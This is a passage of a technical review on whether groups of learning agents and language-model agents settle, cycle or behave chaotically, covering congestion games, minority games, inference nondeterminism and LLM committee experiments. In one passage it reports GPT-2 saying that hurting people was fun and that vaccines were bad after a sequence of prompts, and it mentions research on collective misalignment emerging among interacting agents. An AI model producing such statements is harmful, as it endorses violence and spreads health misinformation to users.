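Users from different developers wouldn't all learn at the same speed. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) gave each type of user its own learning rate and starting preference. The crowd settles if all the types learn slowly, but if b isn't 0.5 and they all learn fast enough, the system is chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense, whatever the mix. Their largest example had 999 types, whose choices still looked erratic after 20,000 rounds.

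In a preprint of the same work, Bielawski and colleagues put the safe limit at a = 8 for the fastest type. For a mixed crowd, the stability condition replaces ab(1 − b) with the average of a·x(1 − x) over the types. Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, this average is below 2 if every a is below 8. Because the condition depends on an average, a few fast learners needn't unsettle a slow crowd. For example, if half the users have a = 2, half have a = 16, and both types split 70 to 30 between the routes, the average is 0.21 × 9 = 1.89, which is just stable, although the fast half alone would be unstable.

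The total load still averages b, since the same calculation works for each type, but the averages for individual types are less reliable. In the simulations, each type's average use of route 1 usually differed from its equilibrium value and changed irregularly with the overall speed of learning. Someone watching the whole route can therefore rely on its average load, but the equilibrium average may not hold for any one developer's systems. The El Farol bar problem, a model of people deciding whether to go to a bar that may be crowded, behaves similarly, in that average attendance is steady but the swings around it vary.

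These results cover different learning speeds but not different learning rules, and the rule can matter a great deal. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared multiplicative weights with a rule based on imitation and a biological model of selection. All three become the same equation if the steps are infinitely small, but with steps of ordinary size they can behave drastically differently, even in games with two players and two moves.

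In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) proved that the two-route game with a large crowd remains chaotic even if users adjust their learning rates, learning faster when the routes have performed about equally and slower when one has been clearly better. Similar adjustments had stabilised some small games.

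### Forgetting

Users in the basic model never forget. An early bad experience on route 1 counts as much in round 1,000 as it did at the time, because z is a running total. In *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022), the users instead discount the past by a fraction σ every round:

z' = (1 − σ)z − a(x − b)

Setting σ = 0 gives the old rule, and with σ = 1 only the latest round counts. For large a, almost every run ends in a two-step cycle if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). Outside that range, the system is chaotic. Forgetting half the past each round therefore prevents chaos for any b between one third and two thirds. For b = 0.7, users must forget at least 57 percent each round to avoid chaos.

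This is the best reply to the claim that learning systems are inherently unpredictable, since one design choice, forgetting part of the past, removes the chaos. But predictability is the only benefit. If the irregular crowd at a = 16 forgets 60 percent of the past each round, it falls into a two-step cycle, with 16 percent of users on route 1 in one round and almost 100 percent in the next. Its total cost is then about 90 percent above the minimum, compared with 28 percent without forgetting.

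With forgetting, the rule for averages also fails. The old terms no longer cancel when z is summed, so the average load on route 1 in this cycle is 58 percent instead of 70. Forgetting also makes the crowd unstable at smaller values of a, because the threshold for a falls as σ rises. An operator who wants stability as well as predictability needs a smaller a, which means slower learning or fewer users per route.

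### Games with many moves and many players

The two-route game is unusually simple, since everyone wants the same thing and there are only two choices. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked what happens in a typical game with many moves. They gave two players 50 moves each, drew the payoffs for every pair of moves at random, and kept those payoffs fixed while the players learned.

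Each player keeps a score Q for every move. After each step, the player reduces all the old scores by a fraction α, the rate of forgetting, and adds to each score the average payoff that move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves. At α = 0.01, a payoff loses half its influence in about 69 steps. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). The intensity of choice, β, determines how strongly the player favours moves with slightly better scores.

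A third number, Γ, describes the game itself. It is the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. At Γ = 0, the payoffs are unrelated.

Learning usually converged when the players forgot quickly and their interests were directly opposed. When they had long memories and their payoffs were closer to uncorrelated, their strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. The most complicated motion appeared at a moderate conflict of interest, with a payoff correlation of around Γ = −0.6, and Galla and Farmer said they did not understand why. With long memories and positively correlated payoffs, learning tended to reach one of many fixed points, depending on where it started.

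The chaos in these games can also be harder to forecast than the chaos on two routes. An observer who doesn't know the rule can forecast by finding a past moment that resembled the present and looking up what happened next. This works if the motion involves only a few independent quantities. Matching each quantity to within a tenth of its range takes about 100 past observations for two quantities, but about 10^20 for 20. Galla and Farmer found chaotic motion with so many independent quantities that it was effectively random, and they conjectured that no learning algorithm could do well in some of these games.

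Payoffs in the chaotic games had long quiet periods and sudden bursts of large changes. Some runs instead wandered for a long time before abruptly settling at a fixed point. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a group of learners has settled, and a group whose payoffs are still changing sharply may settle later.

Even so, different random games with the same Γ, α and β behaved fairly consistently away from the boundary between the stable and unstable regions. Someone who knows these three numbers can therefore often predict whether the players will settle, but not which moves they will make if they don't.

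More players make settling less likely. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players and calculated the boundary for games with very many moves. For unrelated payoffs, learning converges to a single fixed point only if

α/β > √((p − 1)e)

where e is about 2.718 and β is rescaled to allow for the size of the game. The ratio α/β has to exceed 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.5 for 101. If the players have a ratio of 5, a group of ten settles and a group of eleven does not.

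As the number of players with conflicting interests grows, the unstable region eventually covers every ratio. When payoffs always add up to zero, two players settle if they forget at all, but three or more can be chaotic over a range of forgetting rates. When players' interests are aligned, adding players makes it more likely that there are several possible resting points.

Simulations could test this trend only in small games, because a game with ten players and ten moves each requires a hundred billion random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues stopped at five players with four moves each. The simulated boundary moved in the predicted direction, but the formula overestimated the size of the unstable region for these small games.

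A bigger reservation is that the payoffs are random. Each combination of moves has its own unrelated payoff, so one player's switch can completely change the others' payoffs. A shared channel or queue is much more orderly, because only the total number of users matters and each additional user makes it slower. Random games are therefore a better guide to a market with thousands of products and strategies than to a hospital's wireless channel. For shared channels and queues, the two-route formula is more informative. In that formula, the danger comes from the crowd's combined reaction rather than from the number of players itself.

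### Can there be a general rule?

A theorem in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) makes it unlikely that a general theory could predict the outcome for any game and any learning rule. The paper studied a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, in which a move becomes more common at a rate equal to its advantage over the average payoff, with payoffs taken from an ordinary table of numbers.

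They showed how to take essentially any smooth system that changes over time and construct a game whose payoff table makes learners imitate it as closely as desired. Their example was the Lorenz system, a simplified model of moving air that made the "butterfly effect" famous. A general method for predicting learners would therefore also have to predict weather-like systems and nearly everything else that smooth equations can describe.

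The theorem doesn't show that such games are common. Each one needs a specially built payoff table, which may need a great many moves. The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for every game, but there may still be laws that apply to particular kinds of game.

The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell had already proved a different limit in 2003. They called learning *uncoupled* if each player adjusts to the others' behaviour without using the others' payoffs. Competing companies are usually in this position because they can see a rival's prices but not its costs or objectives. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that no smooth, deterministic form of uncoupled learning leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even when the games are limited to those with a single equilibrium.

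Their theorem lets every player use a different rule, so it covers heterogeneous systems more fully than the results on routes or random games. But it shows only that for any combination of the rules it covers, there is some game in which play fails to reach equilibrium, which may not be the game the systems are playing. It also doesn't cover rules that search at random or use a longer record of play.

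### What averages can guarantee

A weaker kind of prediction is still possible despite these results. A learner's *regret* is its average cost minus the average cost of the best single choice in hindsight. A *no-regret* learner's regret shrinks to zero over time, whatever the others do. If all the players are no-regret learners, the distribution of their past joint moves approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are distributions of joint moves from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move while the others carried on as before.

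For example, two hospital devices may share a channel that has room for only one. A device scores 1 if it transmits alone, −1 if both transmit and 0 if it waits. Taking turns is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each device averages 0.5 and would average 0 if it always transmitted or always waited. Another coarse correlated equilibrium has both devices transmitting in a third of the rounds, only the first in another third and only the second in the remaining third. Each device then averages 0, and no fixed choice would improve on that.

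So an observer can infer from zero regret only that collisions occur in at most a third of the rounds. This bound on long-run frequencies holds even if the devices use different no-regret algorithms, but it can't be used to predict what happens in a particular round. The learners in Andrade and colleagues' Lorenz example also have no regret, yet they behave chaotically.

The guarantee is much stronger in the two-route game with a very large crowd. Bielawski and colleagues (2025) explain that every coarse correlated equilibrium of that game is effectively a Nash equilibrium, so no-regret users would be close to the balanced split in almost all rounds. This conclusion doesn't apply to the crowds in the table because their learning rate is fixed, and Chotibut and colleagues showed that users with a fixed learning rate have positive regret whenever they keep swinging around the balanced split.

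The usual remedy is to lower the learning rate over time, but this can take very long to work. Suppose the rate in round T is 1/√T and 10,000 users share the two routes with b = 0.7. Then a falls below the threshold of 9.5 only after about 1.1 million rounds. That is a little over 30 hours for devices that decide ten times a second, and about 3,000 years for sellers that reprice once a day. If the number of users keeps growing fast enough, a may never fall below the threshold.

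### Games in which learners settle

Whether learners converge also depends on their goals. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) studied every game in which two players each choose between two moves, using a family of learning rules that includes many of the standard ones. They looked at each player's best reply to the other's last move.

Learning settles if both players want to match, because their best replies lead to a matching pair of moves and stop there. It also settles if one move is clearly better whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, however, one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If the first player shows heads, the second switches to tails, so the first switches to tails, and the second returns to heads. Fast learners follow this loop and never settle, and Pangallo and colleagues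 found that their play can even be chaotic. Slower or less decisive learners stay near an even mixture of the two moves.

The reward for matching may therefore help to explain why Magistrali and Shani's groups were so orderly.

But competition for something scarce doesn't necessarily produce a loop. Two devices that share a channel with room for one do best by making different choices, and once one transmits and the other waits, neither gains by switching. Pangallo and colleagues found that learners settle in this kind of game too. The result is stable, but which device has to wait depends on the starting state. A large crowd has trouble splitting up this way because its members react alike and at the same time.

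### Models whose weights don't change

Software that learns to set prices or bids from its own results resembles the learners in these theorems. A deployed language model usually doesn't, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use it. The theorems don't apply directly to such a model.

A model that is shown only the last round has a fixed response function. The closest case in the two-route game is full forgetting, σ = 1, for which Bielawski and colleagues proved in 2022 that a crowd either settles or, from almost any start, ends up alternating between two states. The reason also applies to a large crowd of different models, provided each uses a route less the busier it was in the last round. Their combined response then falls as the load rises. Applying a falling response twice gives a rising one, so the load in every second round moves in one direction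 until it settles. The crowd can therefore alternate between two states but can't be chaotic, however different the models are.

This argument fails if any of its conditions fails. A response that first rises with traffic and then falls can produce chaos without any memory, as in the channel equation x' = 4x(1 − x). Many agents also have memory, such as earlier rounds in the prompt or notes they write for themselves. An agent that records which route was slow can adapt from round to round even though its weights never change. It may then behave like a learner with a particular rate of forgetting, but an experimenter would have to measure that rate before using any of the thresholds.

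Learning can also take place outside the model, as when an operator reads the logs each week and rewrites the instructions, or a developer trains the next version on past results. A group of systems that looks settled over a thousand rounds may therefore still be cycling over several months of revisions.

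## The view that small differences decide what groups of language models do

Users in the two-route game react only to the difference in cost between the routes, but a language-model agent reacts to its whole prompt, including details that a person would skip over. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so on this view a trivial difference, such as a reworded sentence, can lead to a different decision. If so, neither testing each model alone nor running the group once shows much about how the group will behave.

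### Twenty versions of one case

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this view with committees of five agents. Each committee spent 20 rounds discussing a policy question, such as which of three systems should finance health care. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option. After the last round, the agents voted privately.

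In the most controlled version of the experiment, the researchers ran the model on their own hardware, removed every source of randomness and confirmed that repeating a run gave identical results. They then changed only the text of the case. Each case had 20 versions: the original, ten AI-written rephrasings and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same numbers, options and constraints.

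The committees still diverged, and in several cases the final decision often changed. Deterministic execution guarantees the same result only when the text is identical, so a small change in the text can still lead to a very different result.

Shimao and colleagues measured the drift by averaging the five agents' preferences in each round and calculating the distance between every pair of runs. If the average preferences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one run and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in another, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. D(t) is the average of these distances in round t. The slope of its logarithm from round 3 to round 20 resembles a Lyapunov exponent, and it was positive for nearly all of the 12 policy questions. The researchers say this doesn't prove chaos in the mathematical sense.

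They also had the agents judge each case once, without discussion. The wording affected these individual decisions too, but discussion usually made the effect larger, especially for the questions on health, income and climate.

### Roles and mixed models

The researchers also ran committees on commercial models, through the providers' servers. Here they changed nothing between runs and set the temperature to zero, at which a model should always choose its most probable next word. The runs still diverged. These are the slopes for the health question:

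| | One model for all five agents | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| No roles | 0.0221 | 0.0947 |
| Assigned roles | 0.0541 | 0.0519 |

The roles were a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. Assigning roles alone raised the slope by 0.0320, and mixing models alone raised it by 0.0726. A mixed committee with roles had a slope of 0.0519, slightly lower than that of a single-model committee with roles. If the two effects added, the slope would have been 0.1267.

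None of these slopes is steep. Over the 17 rounds from round 3 to round 20, a slope of 0.0221 multiplies the gap between runs by 1.5, and a slope of 0.0947 multiplies it by 5. With the irregular crowd in the two-route game, the gap grew fivefold in fewer than four rounds.

The health question also makes roles look more disruptive than they generally were. In the supplementary results for single-model committees, roles raised the slope for six of the 12 questions and lowered it for the other six. The average slope rose from 0.025 to 0.037, but more than half of that increase came from one question about immigration. Shimao and colleagues report that mixed committees without roles also tended to diverge more than uniform ones, but the evidence does not show that every added kind of diversity destabilises a committee.

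On the immigration question, much of the instability came from the chair, whose role was to bring the others to a consensus. It changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while each of the others changed less than once. With roles assigned, 45 percent of identical reruns ended in a decision other than the most common one. When the researchers removed the chair's special instructions, every run reached the same decision, but the median time to a first majority rose from 2 rounds to 16.

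Shortening the agents' memory from the last 15 arguments to the last 3 also lowered the slope for all four questions tested. This fits the idea that differences grow because agents keep reusing earlier text.

### Why identical runs differ

Repeated runs of the same committee of language models can diverge even at temperature zero, usually because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total.

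*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the total. The example uses BF16, a 16-bit number format in which many language models run. Just above 1, this format can store only values about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

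A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every word. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that different types of GPU, the chips that run these models, add numbers in different orders and that some of their circuits also round differently. Other users can affect the order too, because providers process several requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the batch's size changes the way a chip divides up its sums. An agent's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

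Rounding usually makes no difference, because one candidate for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) is much more probable than the rest, but it matters when two candidates are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another system configuration, "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64, so the model chose "have" instead, and the rest of its text continued from that word.

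Yuan and colleagues ran the same models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. That variation disappeared when the model ran with 32-bit numbers.

Computing with more digits doesn't remove the problem in principle. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed a model's input by tiny amounts and followed the effects through its layers. The smallest changes were lost in rounding, somewhat larger ones could cause erratic jumps, and only changes larger than those had effects that reflected the input more than the rounding. Higher precision shifted all three ranges towards smaller changes but didn't eliminate any of them. Cooper and colleagues instead fixed the order of addition, which gave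 identical results on three types of GPU for the layers that do most of the arithmetic.

Fixing the arithmetic doesn't help if the prompt has changed. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template automatically included the date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the new date made up to 38 percent of prompts appear to give different results on different GPUs.

### Close calls in a transcript

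A changed word can change a decision only if it affects the other agents. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced how this happens when a committee of five agents, all using the small model Qwen2.5-7B, discussed the health question.

The researchers looked at the *margin*, the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates for the next token. At selected points in the transcript, they slightly shifted the model's internal state, let it continue, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (12 percent) where the margin was small, and in none of the 2,560 trials where it was large.

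The largest shifts were as big as the internal state itself. Without the two largest sizes, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 small-margin trials and still in none of the large-margin ones. In a separate test of direction, the text changed 43 percent of the time when the shift narrowed the margin and 2.5 percent of the time when the shift widened it.

The researchers then followed 15 of the altered texts until the committee voted. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the agents' preferences or decision changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three. Readers can't tell from the transcript which words were close calls, and most close calls in this small set affected only the wording.

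The researchers selected cases in which the text had already changed, so three changed decisions out of 15 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. They also didn't intend the shifts to match the size of real rounding errors. And because they didn't compare committees with a single model writing alone, the experiment can't show that committees amplify such changes more than one model does.

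### Behaviour that appears only in company

In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) more directly compare how a model behaves alone and with other models. They had two identical copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, produce short texts for 200 rounds. A classifier sorted each output into failed text, a category called D, and everything else.

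At a temperature close to zero, about 4 percent of each copy's output fell into category D when it ran alone. When one copy received the other's messages but couldn't reply, its share rose to about 25 percent, while the sender's stayed at about 4 percent. An observer would not have expected this rise from the sender's output. When the researchers swapped the roles, the other copy's share rose instead, and when both copies received messages, both shares rose.

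Recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect as live ones, whereas giving the receiver more of its own earlier text had little effect. This weakens the claim that only a test of the whole group can reveal such behaviour, because a tester could have found it with one model and a recording.

The order of the messages could also matter. Li and colleagues sent GPT-2 five prewritten questions, four about hurting people or oneself and then one about whether vaccines are bad. GPT-2 said that hurting people was fun and that vaccines were bad. When they reversed the order, it defended vaccines and answered each later question with one "Yes" followed by a string of "No". This was a single pair of runs, so it doesn't show how often order matters.

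GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for current agents. It dates from 2019, isn't trained to follow instructions and easily gets stuck. In the low-temperature runs, the sender failed to produce usable text in at least 60 percent of rounds, while incoming messages largely prevented this failure in the receiver. Li and colleagues report that the difference in category D persists when they exclude the failures. But they use D only as a label for comparing runs, so the rise from 4 to 25 percent doesn't show that the receiver's behaviour became worse.

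Newer models show related effects. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) studied agents that meet in pairs and try to choose the same word. Interaction could strengthen or override a bias the agents already had, or create one in a group of individually neutral agents. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, according to the university City St George's.

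These results are evidence against testing an agent without any information about the agents it interacts with. Testing one agent at a time can still work, since Baumann and Starnini made accurate forecasts from queries to single agents, as long as each prompt described the agent's contacts.

Interaction doesn't always amplify differences, either. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, writing the same persona in a descriptive format instead of a plain one cut cooperation from 98 percent to 23 percent. Against simple opponents with fixed strategies, the same change shifted cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points. Playing against a copy also amplified the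 effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Different words, different decisions, different frequencies

Two runs of a model can produce different text and still have the same practical result. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text only 26 percent of the time, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result 97.6 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, however, changing the format switched 19 percent of its answers between right and wrong. The effect of a change in wording therefore depends on the task and has to be measured for each one.

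The slope that Shimao and colleagues use is a poor substitute for that measurement. The table shows some of their results for the immigration question:

| Committee | Slope | Runs that missed the most common decision |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, temperature 0 | 0.0838 | 45% |
| Roles, temperature 0.0001 | 0.0400 | 40% |
| Roles, chair's instructions removed | 0.0304 | 0% |
| Roles, six rewordings | 0.0300 | 33% |
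| No roles, temperature 0.00001 | 0.0317 | 0% |

The slope in the second row is less than half that in the first, yet decisions were almost as divided. The last three rows have nearly the same slope, but every run reached the same decision in two of them, while a third of the runs differed in the other. The percentages are rough because the samples are small (20 runs per row, except for the six rewordings). Even so, counting decisions is a better way to measure whether they are stable than using the slope.

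A positive slope can also appear while a group is settling on one option, so it isn't enough to show chaos. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula with a majority force of 2, suppose that one group starts with a lead of 0.01 for option A and another with the same lead for option B. At first the gap between them almost doubles each time all the agents choose again, a slope of nearly 0.69. But after about ten rounds, one group has settled on A and the other on B, and small disturbances no longer move either of them, so the groups are hard to forecast only at the start.

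The committees may work in a similar way. On the immigration question, the median committee with roles reached a majority by round 2, before the period over which the researchers measured the slope. The hidden anchors that Pokharel and Dantu estimated would also limit how far most discussions drift. An experimenter could test this by making the small change in round 15 instead of at the start. The difference should disappear if the committee has settled, but the runs should separate again if it is chaotic.

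Even when decisions differ from run to run, their frequencies may be stable. El and colleagues could forecast how often each outcome would occur, although reruns of the same group often ended differently. The immigration results are weak evidence of the same pattern. At eight temperatures from 0 to 0.7, between 40 and 55 percent of runs reached a decision other than the most common one. With 20 runs at each temperature, chance alone would usually produce a wider spread, so the results are consistent with a single rate across all eight. But these figures don't show whether the most common decision was the same at every temperature.

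Ye and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with distribution forecasts. Cooperation fell from 98 to 23 percent when averaged over 30 runs, so the wording of the persona changed the frequencies themselves. A forecast fitted to the plain persona would have failed badly for the descriptive one.

To tell whether rewording changes the probability of each decision or only adds noise, an experimenter would have to run each wording many times with fresh random draws and compare how often each decision occurs. If the frequencies match, a single forecast of the distribution of decisions can cover all the wordings tested. If they differ, the forecaster has to measure the effect of wording or fit the forecast to a sample of the wordings people use. A fully deterministic committee gives the same decision every time it receives the same wording, so the experimenter would instead test whether a second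 set of rewordings produces the decisions in the same proportions as the first.

Detecting an effect of wording takes more runs than Shimao and colleagues used. If one wording leads to a decision 50 percent of the time and another leads to it 70 percent of the time, 20 runs of each estimate the difference with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so an experimenter would often miss it. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is about 7 points. In the test with six rewordings of the immigration question, the researchers ran each wording once, and four committees chose one option while two chose another. Since identical reruns of the original text split 55 to 45, a four-to-two split is no evidence that the wording had any effect.

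## The view that scarcity decides the outcome

An engineer who puts seven devices on one hospital channel can't predict each night's traffic if rewording a prompt can change a group's decision. Johnson argues that the engineer may not need to, because whether the devices share the channel well depends mainly on a number the engineer can calculate before installing them. This number is the *capacity ratio*, C/N, where C is the number of units of the resource available per round and N is the number of systems that may ask for one. If the channel has room for two of the seven devices at a time, the ratio is 2/7, or about 0.29. An *overload* is a round in which more systems ask for a unit than there are units available.

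### Sixty places at the bar

The idea goes back to the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. Every week, 100 people decide separately whether to go to a bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if no more than about 60 turn up. They know only the past attendance figures. If all 100 expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes, so any forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong. In Arthur's simulations, people switched between rules of thumb, and average attendance stayed near 60.

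In 1997, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the puzzle into the *minority game*. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win, so at most just under half of them can win each round. Each player sees which side won in the last m rounds and holds a few strategies, fixed tables that list a choice for every possible history. With m = 2 there are four histories, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. Players track how often each of their tables would have won and follow the best one.

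Small swings in attendance are good, because the winning side can then hold almost half the players. If 101 players toss coins, the number on one side typically differs from its average by about 5. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* reports that, for players with a given number of tables, the general pattern of the swings depends only on the ratio 2^m/N. The numerator is 2^m, rather than the much larger number of possible tables, because most tables are near-copies of others. *The Minority Game* explains that only about 2^m of them are completely different.

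When the ratio is small, many players hold similar tables, react alike and lose together, and the swings can be much larger than with coin tosses. When it is very large, the players' choices are so unrelated that the result is like tossing coins. The swings are smallest in between, when 2^m is of the same order as the number of players. For 101 players with two tables each, this happens with a memory of five or six rounds.

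Near this minimum, the players do better than they would by tossing coins, even though they don't communicate. *On the Minority Game* explains that a table earns a high score by disagreeing with the tables that most other players are using, so players who follow their best table spread out.

According to *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (2016), which applies the game to wireless networks, the outcome is unpredictable when the ratio is below its best value. In that case, a player can't tell from the recent record which side will win next, but someone who knows only m and N can still predict that the swings will be large.

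### Crowds and anticrowds

Johnson helped to develop a theory that calculates the swings from the sizes of groups. It pairs each strategy with its exact opposite. The players who use the strategy form a *crowd*, and those who use the opposite form an *anticrowd*, which always goes to the other side. If they have n₁ and n₂ members and each side is equally likely, the number they send to one side is either n₁ or n₂. The variance of that number is (n₁ − n₂)²/4. If the pairs move independently, the total is

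variance of attendance = sum over all pairs of (n₁ − n₂)²/4

If 101 players all act independently, each is a crowd of one, so the variance is 101/4 and the typical swing is about 5. The swing rises to 50.5 if all 101 use the same strategy, and falls to 0.5 if a crowd of 51 faces an anticrowd of 50. Large groups therefore don't cause large swings if equally large groups oppose them.

*Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game* compared this calculation with simulations of 101 players who had two, three or four strategies each. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks* reports quantitative agreement for several variants of the game. But those players are short programs with known strategy tables, and applying the theory to language models requires finding out which groups form.

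### What coins would do

An observer needs to know how often overloads would happen by chance before blaming or crediting the agents. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, propose a baseline in which each system ignores the past and requests the resource with probability C/N, where C is capacity and N is the number of systems, so that average demand equals capacity.

With three systems and one unit, each system requests the unit with probability 1/3. The probability that none requests it is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the probability that exactly one does is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. The remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9 percent, are overloads. With four systems and two units, each system requests a unit with probability 1/2. Exactly three systems request one in 4 of the 16 equally likely cases, and all four do in 1 case, so the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25 percent.

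Even for coins, the capacity ratio isn't quite enough to determine the result. With 100 systems and 50 units, the ratio is again 0.5, but overloads occur in 46 percent of rounds. (Most are mild, since demand is typically within about 5 of capacity.)

The three systems could also cause fewer overloads than they do in the baseline. If each asks with probability 1/5 instead of 1/3, overloads fall to 10.4 percent, but the unit sits idle in 51 percent of rounds instead of 30 percent. An overload rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the unit sits idle.

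### Seven small models

Johnson's experiment had seven devices compete for between one and six units. Each ran a small language model from the GPT-2, OPT or Pythia family, with 124 to 410 million parameters. In every round, the model received the recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next digit. Code outside the model added up the model's probabilities for the digits that would keep demand within capacity. The total, q, was the model's estimate of the probability that the next round would be safe.

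The device didn't simply act on q. It also had a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it asked with probability

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If q is 0.3, a pure *follower* (p = 1) asks with probability 0.3, while a pure *anti-follower* (p = 0) does the opposite of what the forecast suggests and asks with probability 0.7. A device scored a point if it asked and demand stayed within capacity, or if it did not ask and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

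Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Dispositions adapt to results | Devices form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

He calculated the results for the first two levels mathematically and simulated the others, with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds at each capacity. When units were scarce, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most, and levels 4 and 5 also did badly. With five or six units for the seven devices, levels 4 and 5 had almost no overloads. The overload curves for all five levels crossed near the point where there were half as many units as devices (C/N = 0.5).

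Johnson found the crossover with 11 and 15 devices as well as with the original seven. With 15 devices, letting them form groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there were 6 units and raised it by 8.9 points when there were 10 units.

He attributes the effect of grouping to the sizes of the groups, because a group that acts together adds the square of its size to the possible variance of demand. The seven devices usually split into two opposing groups of three and one device on its own, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven moved together. Splitting up therefore limits the swings in demand. When there are plenty of units, groups of three or four fit within the capacity, but they still make demand more variable than it needs to be.

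Johnson draws practical advice from this. He recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations give all the cars the same cheap software, and that a city with five stations invest in different models that learn. (He also discloses that he co-founded a firm that advises on AI deployment.)

### How much of the crossover is arithmetic

Johnson describes Level 1 as identical models without learning, but he calculates its results as if each device flipped a coin weighted to request the resource with probability C/N. This gives Level 1 an advantage, because someone has to tell the devices the capacity ratio. The comparison under scarcity is therefore partly between devices already set to the right average demand and devices that have to find it.

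The opposite case is a device that tosses a fair coin whatever the capacity. For seven devices, the overload rates in percent are:

| Units available | Coins matched to capacity | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 93.8 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 77.3 |
| 3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 35.9 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 36.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 34.0 | 0.8 |

The two columns cross between three and four units, at a capacity ratio of about 0.5, so the crossover doesn't require language models, learning or groups. When only one unit was available, Johnson's most sophisticated devices overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, close to the 93.8 percent for fair coins.

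Johnson's choice of dispositions makes this resemblance likely. The seven models' dispositions start out evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so they add up to 3.5. If all seven models make the same estimate q, the expected number of requests is 3.5q + 3.5(1 − q), which is 3.5 for any q. The dispositions can drift later, but he reports that average demand in the grouped population stayed at around 3 or 4 even when more units were available.

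The capacity ratio predicts the results here because any population that asks for a resource about half the time will overload it when it is scarce and underuse it when it is plentiful. The devices' sophistication isn't needed to explain this. In the city with five charging stations, cars that decided by tossing fair coins would cause overloads in only about 6 percent of rounds, with no learning or differences between models.

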